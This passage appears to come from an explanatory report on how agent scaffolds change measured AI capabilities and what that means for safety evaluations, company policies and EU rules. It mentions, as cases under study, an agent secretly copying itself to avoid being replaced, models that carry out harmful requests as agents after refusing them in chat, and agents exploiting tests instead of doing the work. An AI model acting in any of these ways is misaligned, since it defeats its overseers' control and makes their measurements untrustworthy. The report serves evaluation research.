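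Their argument concerns an assumption they call scaffold-generalization, which is that a model's answers to short descriptions of situations predict its behaviour in real ones once it has a scaffold. Their example is a model that works inside an AI company, which is about to replace it with a newer version. An evaluator using a questionnaire would tell the model this, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. An agent in the same position would receive lunch plans, office chat, a fire-safety policy, a file listing and, somewhere among them, one cheerful email about an upgrade. Without being asked anything, it would have to notice the email and work out what the upgrade meant for it, and copying itself would take a series of ordinary commands.

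The agent's inputs are longer and messier than the questionnaire's, and it can take many actions that no questionnaire lists. It acts over many steps and adjusts to what happens, and its scaffold may add planning and memory that change how it reasons. The questionnaire is a good guide only if the model behaves much the same despite these differences.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite several studies in which safe behavior in chat did not carry over to agentic tasks. In some, models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. They call this evidence preliminary and consider whether safe behavior carries over an open empirical question.

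Gringras found that ReAct and the critic scaffold each changed the average safety score by less than a point. This does not establish the assumption, because the models were still answering benchmark questions. The study tested whether answers stay the same when the scaffold changes, but did not test whether answers predict actions. Even for answers, a single overall safety score was unreliable. Gringras estimated its reliability at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain to support a decision about releasing a model.

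Leaving out the scaffold can make a model's conduct look better or worse than it will be, but it usually makes the model look less capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study of machine-learning competitions in which a scaffold raised the share of o1-preview's solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%. A model that can only describe how it would do such work will nearly always score lower than one that can run code and look at the results.

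### A 29-point gap in an older model

Starace cites one of the clearest measurements of an elicitation gap, from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025). Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues wanted to predict how well future agents would do, so they needed scores from many models in the same scaffold. They built a simple one with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in this scaffold, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

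If the threshold had been 50%, an evaluation with the simple scaffold would have placed the model below it, even though the model scored well above it with the better scaffold. Better planning accounts for only some of the 29-point gap. According to Pimpale and colleagues, top scaffolds usually give a model more tools or let it use more computation, and they often build in knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and retrying. Part of the gap therefore comes from the extra tools and computation, and any part that comes from knowledge of the benchmark may not carry over to other kinds of work.

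Pimpale and colleagues also forecast scores for January 2026 under light and heavy elicitation. The forecasts were 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The gap for Cybench is only a third as large, which they attribute to people having put far less work into getting good results on it. A small gap between the ordinary score and the best known score may therefore mean that there is little improvement left to find, or that few people have looked for it. Cybersecurity is one of the areas where companies test for danger, so the smaller gap is not very reassuring.

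The gap on SWE-bench Verified has since shrunk for the strongest models. Claude Opus 5.5 passes about 93% of the tasks in a minimal scaffold, so a better scaffold could add at most about 7 points. The 2025 figure of 29 points is therefore a poor estimate of the error for a current frontier model on routine coding. The smaller gap doesn't show that strong models have stopped depending on their scaffolds, because the benchmark leaves them so little room to improve.

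### Time horizons as lower bounds

Time horizons matter more directly for judgements about risk. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, calls its results "a reasonable lower bound" because elicitation was limited and some models might be somewhat more capable than measured. Most of the models ran in one basic scaffold with Python and Bash commands, but OpenAI's o1-preview and o1 got different ones because they seemed to struggle with using tools and responding to feedback.

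Kwa and colleagues also spent little on each attempt. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have earned for the same work. Someone misusing a model could afford many more attempts and keep the best, at least on tasks where success is easy to recognise, so the model's best performance at a realistic budget may be well above the measured figure.

The formula behind the time horizon makes it possible to estimate how much a scaffold could matter. Kwa and colleagues fit each agent's results with the curve

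chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when t = h. They found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time is 4 to 6 times shorter than the length it completes half the time, which implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

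Suppose a better scaffold raises success from 50% to 60% on tasks at the agent's time horizon and leaves the steepness of the curve unchanged. The time horizon would then grow by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months, so a 10-point error would equal four to five months of progress. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a shorter doubling time of about 129 days for models since 2023, so the same error would equal about three months.

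### Commercial scaffolds against general ones

Companies put a great deal of work into their own coding scaffolds, so time horizons measured in simpler ones might be much too short. METR tested this in February 2026 by comparing Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, the scaffold in which several model calls propose and rate each action.

To check whether chance could explain the results, it recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably at least as good, although the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex with other models had not found major improvements either.

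The commercial scaffolds might have done better under different conditions. Their developers built them mainly for work with a person who checks in and replies, but the tests had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, which no one was there to accept. METR thinks that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, might improve the results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be a large error for a safety evaluation.

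Preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Using either scaffold for both models would have lowered one model's time horizon. The main comparison therefore shows that a commercial scaffold improved little on a general scaffold that already suited the model, but it doesn't show that any reasonable scaffold would work as well.

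The estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so a 1.6-fold error from the scaffold would fit easily within it. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, a METR researcher agreed that such ranges are large but said they come mostly from uncertainty about the tasks. Since every model faces the same tasks, differences between models are still generally meaningful. The same reasoning applies to two scaffolds tested on the same tasks. It helps less when comparing a model with a fixed danger threshold, because that comparison depends on the absolute estimate.

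### Multiplying nine losses

A scaffold is only one of the choices that can lower a score. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate how such losses might add up. They start from a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, by Claude Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to the maximum, and apply nine downgrades one after another, including less reasoning, a lower-tier model, a worse scaffold and fewer tools. Each downgrade keeps a fraction G of the score that was left:

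final score = 80.8% × G₁ × G₂ × … × G₉ ≈ 80.8% × 0.12 ≈ 10%

Small losses compound, so nine downgrades that each keep 90% of the score would together keep 39%. Of the fractions that Gringras and Salahshoor name, the lowest are 0.53 for the scaffold and 0.69 for tools.

Multiplying the fractions assumes that each downgrade removes the same share of the score regardless of what else has changed. Gringras and Salahshoor call this assumption a simplification, and some results contradict it. For example, turning off Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's private reasoning seemed to lower its score only in the minimal scaffold.

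The assumption can make the total loss look too small or too large. If either private reasoning or a good scaffold is enough to make a model plan, losing one lowers performance only a little but losing both lowers it a lot, so multiplying the two small losses gives too small a total. But an agent without the tools to open a file will fail nearly every coding task, and a worse scaffold can hardly lower its performance further, so multiplying gives too large a total.

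Several of the fractions also compare different models. The scaffold figure of 0.53 compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of that loss reflects the difference between model generations. Pimpale's study happens to give the same ratio for a single model (33 divided by 62.2), though with different budgets. Only three of the nine fractions come from direct measurements on the benchmark, and all three compare different models. The other six are estimates based on the nearest published comparisons. The figure of 0.12 therefore illustrates how a careless test of an old model could mislead readers about the best current systems, but it is not suitable for correcting a particular model's score.

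The main part of *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, gives a more solid reason for concern. Among papers with readable full text that tested a model able to use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had access to them during the test, so readers of the rest cannot tell whether the test left out something important.

### Do evaluations systematically underestimate models?

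In evaluations of misuse risk, a poor scaffold causes a systematic error, meaning one that tends in one direction and that more runs do not remove. Running the scaffold a hundred times gives a precise score that is still too low. Evaluators typically have a few weeks and a limited budget, and they may leave some of the product's safety measures switched on, all of which tends to lower the score. People who look for better scaffolds after release have much more time.

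The best objection is that good scaffolds often produce similar results, as METR's comparison and the reruns in *What Does a Harness Buy?* suggest. If an evaluator already uses a good scaffold, the remaining error on coding tasks may be only a few points.

That is reassuring for software work, where thousands of engineers have already looked for improvements, but less so in other domains. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory alone raised some frontier models' scores by 25 points or more. Comparing existing scaffolds can't show how well a model would do with a better one. So in a new domain, similar scores from two scaffolds are weak evidence that the model can't score much higher.

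Another objection is that most attackers are less skilled than the evaluators. Misuse risk depends on the best score an attacker can actually reach, which may be well below the ceiling for a person working alone with a downloaded agent. An evaluation by experts with a large budget could then overestimate the risk from that person. But once one capable person publishes a good scaffold, others can run it without the skill to build it.

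The objection is stronger when a good scaffold requires rare knowledge of the task. The strong models that wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini could learn from a set of questions with answers. Someone planning an unusual crime has no such set and may find out only at the end whether the scaffold worked. Expert groups would have less trouble, so a single figure for "attackers" obscures wide differences between them, and a company has to decide which attackers it is trying to stop.

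Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks can also make scores too high, because the evaluator may build in hints that no real task would provide. Kwa and colleagues reduced this problem by developing their scaffolds on separate practice tasks. Fitting a scaffold to a task is not always a mistake, because an attacker with one goal can do the same, and prompts for finding a bug and testing a fix would be useful on most real software. The score is inflated only to the extent that the hints would be useless or unavailable outside the test.

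Faulty marking can also cause overestimates. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, the agent had exploited the test instead of doing the work. At that rate, an agent that appeared to succeed on 50% of such tasks would really have succeeded on at most about 42%. An 8-point overestimate would cancel out many of the scaffold effects measured on coding tasks.

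It is also unclear how often underestimation has led people to wrong conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor compared papers with negative and positive conclusions about AI, and found no clear difference in how far the tested models were behind the best available. This result doesn't support the idea that outdated models explain the negative conclusions, but it tests only part of the argument because their measure covers a model's general ability and not its scaffold.

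For misuse, "systematically" fairly describes the direction of the error when an evaluator uses one generic scaffold and marks the results correctly. The word is misleading if it suggests that the error is always large, because the error seems to be small for strong models in good coding scaffolds. It can be large for weak models, unfamiliar kinds of task and scaffolds that discard information. For deployment, the word doesn't correctly describe even the direction, because an evaluator may easily have a better scaffold than the customer.

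### Why a score can become out of date

The ceiling is a maximum over scaffolds, and people keep inventing new ones. The best known score for a given model at a fixed budget can therefore rise after its release, but should not fall, even though the model does not change. Freehand, for example, raised the scores of existing frontier models by about 5 points on average. A gain of that size would push a model that a company had cleared at 46% over a threshold of 50%.

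Falling prices have a similar effect. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, a misuser can make ten times as many attempts for the same money, and a ceiling stated for the old number of attempts no longer describes what that person can do.

Weak models may gain the most from scaffolding, since strong models can now write scaffolds for them, as Qian and colleagues showed. Every new frontier model could write scaffolds for earlier models. A developer can rerun its evaluation of an earlier model at any time. It can also add safeguards if it still controls the model, but it cannot withdraw the model once it has published the weights.

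Some things limit how far an old model can improve. It may have learned habits from one scaffold during training and do badly in newer ones, as Thangarajah and colleagues found. Its context window may also be too short for scaffolds that depend on long histories. And some tasks require knowledge or judgement that the model lacks. A scaffold can get around this by supplying the answer itself, but then the score is no longer a good measure of the model's ability.

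Newer models also make many old scores less important. If time horizons double every 129 days, a scaffold that doubled an old model's time horizon would gain about as much as waiting four months for a newer model. Most people who want more capability will switch models. The old score still matters when a misuser has a reason to stay with the old model and improve its scaffold, because the newer one refuses harmful requests more reliably, costs too much to run at scale, or is available only through a company that monitors its use.

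## How evaluators can account for scaffolds

Several large AI companies have promised to look for good scaffolds before they conclude that a model is safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Seven of the developers promise in their policies to elicit a model's full capabilities in tests, while Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA do not.

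### What companies promise and what the EU asks for

The table summarises the seven promises as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | Promise about elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use the best scaffolds available at the time, the strongest settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses |
| Anthropic | Consider the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker would have, and test without safety training that could hide a capability |
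| Google DeepMind | Use scaffolds that make the test more like the systems people will probably build with the model |
| Meta | Account for the tools and scaffolds a particular attacker might use, and possibly for the attacker's budget |
| Microsoft | Fine-tune or scaffold the model to raise the capability under test, with effort scaled to the attackers in question |
| G42 | Use prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agent tools to avoid underestimating the model |
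| Amazon | Run "maximal capability evaluations" |

Most of these promises concern the capability ceiling, while Google DeepMind's is closer to deployment performance. None of them specifies how many scaffolds to try, what budget to use or how many reruns to do, so a company could keep its promise by running one scaffold once and deciding that it was the best available.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company used to set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and keep a sixfold buffer below its danger thresholds. In October 2024, it replaced both with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers, because specific methods could become outdated. The version in force since July 2026 has no comparable clause on elicitation. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk and a public report on the results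 every three to six months. Outsiders now have less to hold the company to, but the change doesn't show that Anthropic elicits less, because it covers legal requirements in separate documents.

OpenAI's promise still seems to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was still applying the *Preparedness Framework* in August, when it concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model.

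The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, is more specific. Companies that sign it must use elicitation that is at least state of the art. It must match both what relevant misusers could elicit and how the model is expected to be used, for example with an equivalent scaffold and tools. Signatories therefore have to estimate both the ceiling, at least for realistic attackers, and deployment performance.

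Under the Code, evaluators also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. It describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. It lists adequate samples, separate training and test data, and reruns under varied conditions only as examples of how a company might show that its results are valid.

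Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to start enforcing the underlying rules in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would score 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the four areas. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and without that definition, even a perfectly elicited score does not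 determine what the company should do.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, but a company with a vague policy may still test carefully. They also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite came after their assessment. In its change log, Anthropic explains why it removed the numbers in 2024, but for the later rewrite it only refers readers to a separate summary.

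Government institutes can help by giving testers common tools. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, the evaluation software that Starace used. Shared software lets two testers run the same scaffold, but they still have to decide which scaffolds to try and how much to tune them. Institutes that test together have to agree on these choices. The UK institute worked on this with its US and Singaporean counterparts in a joint exercise in late 2024, which *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* mentions as the starting point for Gringras's study.

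### Deciding what the score is for

An evaluator should write down what the score will measure before running the test. Zhu and colleagues suggest stating whether the test concerns a model inside a reference scaffold or a complete agent, which parts stay fixed, whether the claim covers one set of conditions or several, and which other results are comparable. They draw an analogy with motor racing, where engineers can compare two engines on a test bench, but a faster lap doesn't mean the engine is better because lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tyres and the strategy.

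Zhu and colleagues focus mainly on comparing candidates, whereas a safety decision often compares one model with a fixed threshold. For that decision, the evaluator also has to describe the attacker, including the effort and money available. The Code of Practice does this in its rules on protecting model weights from theft, where it describes roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. An evaluator could describe misusers in the same way and set the test's budget to match.

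For deployment, the description is simpler. It names the product, its version, its tools and the safety measures that its users cannot switch off.

### Running more than one scaffold

To estimate a model's capability ceiling, the evaluator should run at least a minimal scaffold, a structured one and the developer's own. The minimal scaffold shows what the model does when the scaffold doesn't constrain it. The structured one may help models that give up early or fail to check their work. It should let the model revise its plan, because planning without tools halved Haiku's score on GAIA's easier questions. The developer's own scaffold matters because the model may have learned to work in it during training.

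*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* shows how much an evaluation can miss when it uses only one scaffold. It reports an experiment that ran three frontier models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with minimal, improved and full scaffolds, testing each combination twice. The improved scaffold added compressed memory and automatic retries to the minimal one. The full scaffold also had the model check itself at every step, monitored for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

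| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

An evaluator who ran only the minimal scaffold would have underestimated these models by at least 8.5 to 13 points. All three gained, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The paper's other conclusions have weaker support. It reports that scaffolds caused 7.8 times as much variance as models did, but the experimenters had picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which limited how much variance the models could cause. It also reports that the order of two models reversed in 6 of 9 comparisons between scaffolds. But 8 of the 9 gaps between models were 3 points or smaller, and on 100 tasks chance can easily produce or reverse gaps of that size.

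The paper recommends testing at least two models, each in the same two scaffolds, while keeping the tasks, environment, marking and stopping rules constant. This is enough to estimate how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model. However, an evaluator who wants to know the most that one model can do learns more from adding a third scaffold than from testing a second model.

### Matching tools and budgets

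The minimal and structured scaffolds should have the same tools. Otherwise the evaluator can't tell whether a gain came from the plan or from something like a better search service, as happened in Starace's study. The developer's own scaffold usually comes with its own tools, and removing them would defeat the purpose of testing it, so it is better to run it as it is and treat its score as one more candidate for the best.

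Budgets are harder to match. Giving each scaffold the same number of steps favors one that does more in each step, while giving each the same number of tokens can cut off one that reads a lot before it acts. For misuse, the most relevant limit is usually money or time, because an attacker would run out of those. Evaluators should test whether the limit they choose affects the results by raising it, as METR did with Claude Opus 4.5.

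Other differences are easy to overlook. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter can reject a request before the model produces anything, and a test that records only final answers will count this as the model's failure. The same model weights can also produce different text in different serving software, and a small difference early in a task can change everything after it. With live web search, two scaffolds tested a week apart may find different pages. A stored collection of documents solves that problem for comparing scaffolds, but it may be less realistic for estimating how a deployed product performs.

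The evaluator should then rerun each combination often enough to support the decision at hand, which could mean nine runs or more for a difference of 2 points. Someone also has to read the logs to see why a model scored zero, because a better scaffold fixes unreadable tool calls but not a lack of knowledge.

### Why the best score needs fresh tasks

Luck inflates the best of several scores, as it does on leaderboards, even if every single score is fair. Suppose that five scaffolds are equally good and that each measured score varies around the true one with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the average overstatement in the top score is

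overstatement = c × σ

where σ is the standard deviation and c depends only on the number of scaffolds.

| Equally good scaffolds | c | Overstatement when σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |

The last row matters even to evaluators who publish only one scaffold, because an engineer may have tried 20 versions of its prompt on the test tasks and kept the best. This still biases the score upward, though by less than in the table, because similar versions tend to succeed by chance on the same tasks.

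Rerunning the winning scaffold on the same tasks removes only part of the overstatement, because reruns average out lucky runs but not the advantage of tasks that happen to suit the scaffold. If the 3 points consist of 1.5 points from variation between runs and 2.6 from the choice of tasks (combined as the square root of the sum of their squares), then even unlimited reruns would reduce the overstatement only from 3.5 points to 3.0.

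To avoid inflated scores, evaluators can tune and compare scaffolds on one set of tasks, then report the winner's score on another set that played no part in the choice. Any luck that helped the scaffold win does not carry over to the new tasks, so the new score is correct on average for that scaffold on similar tasks. It is still only a lower bound on what the model could score with the best possible scaffold.

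The bias depends on the scaffolds performing similarly. If one is truly 15 points better than the rest, it will score highest almost every time, and its score will be about right. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether one scaffold is that much better, so the separate set is still worth having.

Splitting the tasks makes the final score less precise. With 300 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error of a single run is about 2.9 points. If the evaluator uses 100 tasks for tuning and reports on the other 200, it rises to about 3.5. This loss is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities, which may have only a few dozen tasks. In that case the evaluator can tune on one half and report on the other, then swap the halves and average the two results. The two rounds of tuning may select different scaffolds, so the average measures how well the selection method works rather than how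 well any one scaffold does.

A related mistake is to count a task as solved if any scaffold solved it. This measure makes sense for misuse, since attackers can try several scaffolds, but the score also rises with the number of attempts. If a model has a 40% chance of solving each task on each attempt, three attempts will solve about 78% of the tasks even if they all use the same scaffold. A fair comparison sets one run on each of three scaffolds against three runs on a single scaffold.

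### Publishing the configuration

Readers can interpret a score only if they know what produced it. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes publishing a standard "Harness Card" with every result. The card would list the environment and budgets, the tools and their error messages, the memory rules, the agent loop and its retries, the logs, the checks on the model's work, and the permissions and points that require human approval. Evaluators could still use different scaffolds, but a reader with two cards could at least see, for example, that one agent had automatic retries and the other did not.

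A summary card would miss some details that changed results in earlier sections, such as a cap on the length of a single response, so publishing the actual files is safer. In *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, Chlebus reports that NVIDIA has published full evaluation settings with its models since Nemotron 3 Nano, including prompts, sampling settings and scoring. Chlebus also warns against reporting the best run instead of the average, and asks whether a test scores empty or cut-off answers as zero or drops them. Few of the academic papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited come close to this standard.

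Publishing every detail of a dangerous-capability evaluation is risky because the scaffold that best elicits the capability is also the most useful for misuse. The Code of Practice addresses this by having companies keep detailed evaluation records for the EU's AI Office while letting them remove sensitive parts from the summaries they publish. Evaluators could similarly publish the budget, the number of scaffolds and reruns, and how they chose between them, but share the scaffold itself only with regulators and other testers.

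### Testing a safety scaffold in four versions

Testing a model with and without a safety scaffold shows only the combined effect of the scaffold's parts. To find out what a misuser could gain by keeping some parts and deleting others, the evaluator needs to test four versions: neither planning nor restrictions, planning only, restrictions only, and both. Restrictions include any check that can block an action.

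Suppose a company regards a model as dangerous if it completes 50% of a set of harmful tasks, and the company's tests give the following results (the numbers are invented).

| Model | Neither | Planning only | Restrictions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 52% | 34% | 43% |
| Strong | 70% | 66% | 64% | 62% |

Testing the weak model with and without the safety scaffold would compare 40% with 43%. Both scores are below the threshold, and the scaffold seems to make almost no difference. But a misuser who kept only the planning part would gain 12 points, enough to put the model over the threshold. Planning hinders the strong model, so a misuser of that model would do best to delete the whole scaffold. No single version gives the highest score for both models.

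The restrictions-only version helps to explain the result. Restrictions cost the weak model 6 points without a plan and 9 points with one. The difference between those costs, 3 points, is the interaction between planning and restrictions. It might mean that the plans include steps that the restrictions then block. The interaction is

both − planning only − restrictions only + neither = 43 − 52 − 34 + 40 = −3

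Evaluators should be slow to explain an interaction of −3 points. If each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the interaction has a standard error of 6 points, so −3 could easily be chance. The 12-point gain from planning has a standard error of about 4.2 points and is much harder to dismiss as chance. The score of 52% is only 2 points above the threshold, so the weak model is best read as at the threshold, not clearly over it.

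If users cannot remove any part of the scaffold, the relevant result is the one with both parts in place. If they can build their own scaffolds, the company should use the highest of the four results. It should also test all four configurations on ordinary tasks, because customers have a reason to remove a restriction that makes the model perform much worse.

CaMeL's planning is harder to separate from its restrictions, because the plan is also the restriction. A planning-only version would be a different scaffold, but testing it would still help estimate what someone could build from the same idea for misuse.

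### Leaving room for scaffolds that do not exist yet

Even a careful search covers only the scaffolds that people have thought of. One response is to act before the measured score reaches the danger threshold:

act if the measured score ≥ threshold − margin

The margin has to cover measurement error and whatever new scaffolds might add before the next test. If the threshold is 50% and the company allows 4 points for error and 6 for future scaffolds, it would act at 40%.

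Stelling and colleagues support margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and note that better scaffolds can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model stays the same. The Code of Practice asks for a "sufficiently wide" margin when a company wants lighter treatment for a model on the grounds that it is no riskier than an earlier one, but gives no number. Anthropic said in 2024 that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be, which was one reason it dropped its sixfold buffer.

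Past gains from scaffolds, such as those from Freehand and from better memory on ARC-AGI-3, give evaluators some idea of how large a margin to allow for scaffolds, but the gains vary too much between domains to use the same margin for all of them. A margin of 5 points might be reasonable for routine coding but far too small for a kind of task that few people have built scaffolds for.

A margin in percentage points also works poorly near the ends of the scale, since going from 2% to 7% is a much bigger change than going from 50% to 55%. For time horizons, a ratio works better. If the company considers a horizon of 40 hours dangerous and thinks a new scaffold could double the measured horizon, it should act at 20 hours.

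Wide margins also cause problems. If the margin is 30 points, nearly every new model might trigger expensive safeguards, and staff may stop taking the warnings seriously. The alternative is better measurement. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 AI researchers and officials, lists more precise risk measurement as an open problem partly because it would reduce the need for large margins. Better measurement can shrink the part of the margin that covers measurement error, but it can do less about the part that covers scaffolds nobody has invented yet.

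Regular retesting helps with better scaffolds that appear after a test, because the margin then has to last only until the next test. Many companies' rules tie retesting to changes the companies make themselves. In the policies that METR quotes, Google DeepMind reassesses later versions of a model if their abilities have grown, and Amazon retests before major updates. An outsider who publishes a much better scaffold changes neither the model nor the product, so it is unclear whether this would trigger a retest.

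Anthropic's earlier policy handled this case better because it called for a new assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Its current reports cover every publicly deployed model and appear at least every six months, so the company could regularly test old models with new scaffolds, but the current policy doesn't require it to. A company can't withdraw a model once its weights are published, so the margin for such a model has to cover the whole time that people might use it, and should be much wider.

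### What the extra runs cost

TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* cites an estimate that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 21,730 agent runs cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. One pass through GAIA could cost nearly $3,000 before savings from caching (reusing text the model has already processed).

The procedure above takes 1,300 runs. Trying three scaffolds once on each of 100 tuning tasks takes 300, and running the best one five times on each of 200 fresh tasks takes another 1,000. At $2 a run, that costs about $2,600. But the tasks that matter most for safety can take an agent many hours. At $100 a run, the same procedure costs $130,000, and the engineers who tune the scaffolds may cost more than that.

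Because the ceiling is a maximum, an evaluator can stop testing for misuse once one scaffold scores well above the threshold, provided that the marking is right and the budget is realistic. The full procedure is necessary only for clearing a model, and even then mostly when the score is close to the threshold. A model that solves 3% of the tasks in three different scaffolds, with a threshold of 50%, probably doesn't need ten reruns, but somebody should still read its logs in case all three scaffolds share a fault.

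The evaluator can also drop a scaffold that is far behind after the first 50 tasks. Dropping one that is slightly behind is riskier, because the order of scaffolds with close scores is mostly luck at that stage.

### One scaffold for every model or the best for each

Researchers disagree about whether to give every model the same scaffold. A shared scaffold is cheaper and makes scores comparable over time. It also limits a developer's freedom to choose a setup that suits its aims. A company has a reason to look for the best scaffold when it wants to sell a model, but to stop looking when it wants to show that the model is harmless.

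The main objection is that no shared scaffold is neutral, because some models have learned to work in something like it and others have not. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites results from SWE-bench Pro in which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a shared scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code. The shared-scaffold scores were a fair measure of how the models performed in that scaffold, but reading 45.9% as the limit of Opus's ability would have underestimated it by almost 10 points.

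Giving each model its best scaffold avoids this error but introduces another, because the scores then depend on how much work people put into each model's scaffold. A popular model whose thousands of users tune scaffolds for it may look more capable than an obscure one that is just as good. The paper accepts both approaches if evaluators disclose the scaffold, but admits that disclosure alone may not stop people from choosing scaffolds that serve their own interests.

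The best scaffold for each model is the right choice when testing against a danger threshold, because the threshold concerns the most a model can do. A shared scaffold is better for tracking progress across models. Evaluators can report both results with little extra work by including the shared scaffold among those they test to find each model's best.

The evaluator could also hold constant the effort spent on each model's scaffold, instead of the scaffold itself. Every model would get the same number of engineer-hours, the same practice tasks and the same budget for trying out changes. Strong models can now write scaffolds for weaker ones, so an AI builder with a fixed budget could do this work for much less money than engineers. But the scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' study varied considerably in quality, so an evaluator would need several builders. A builder might also write better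 scaffolds for models that resemble itself.
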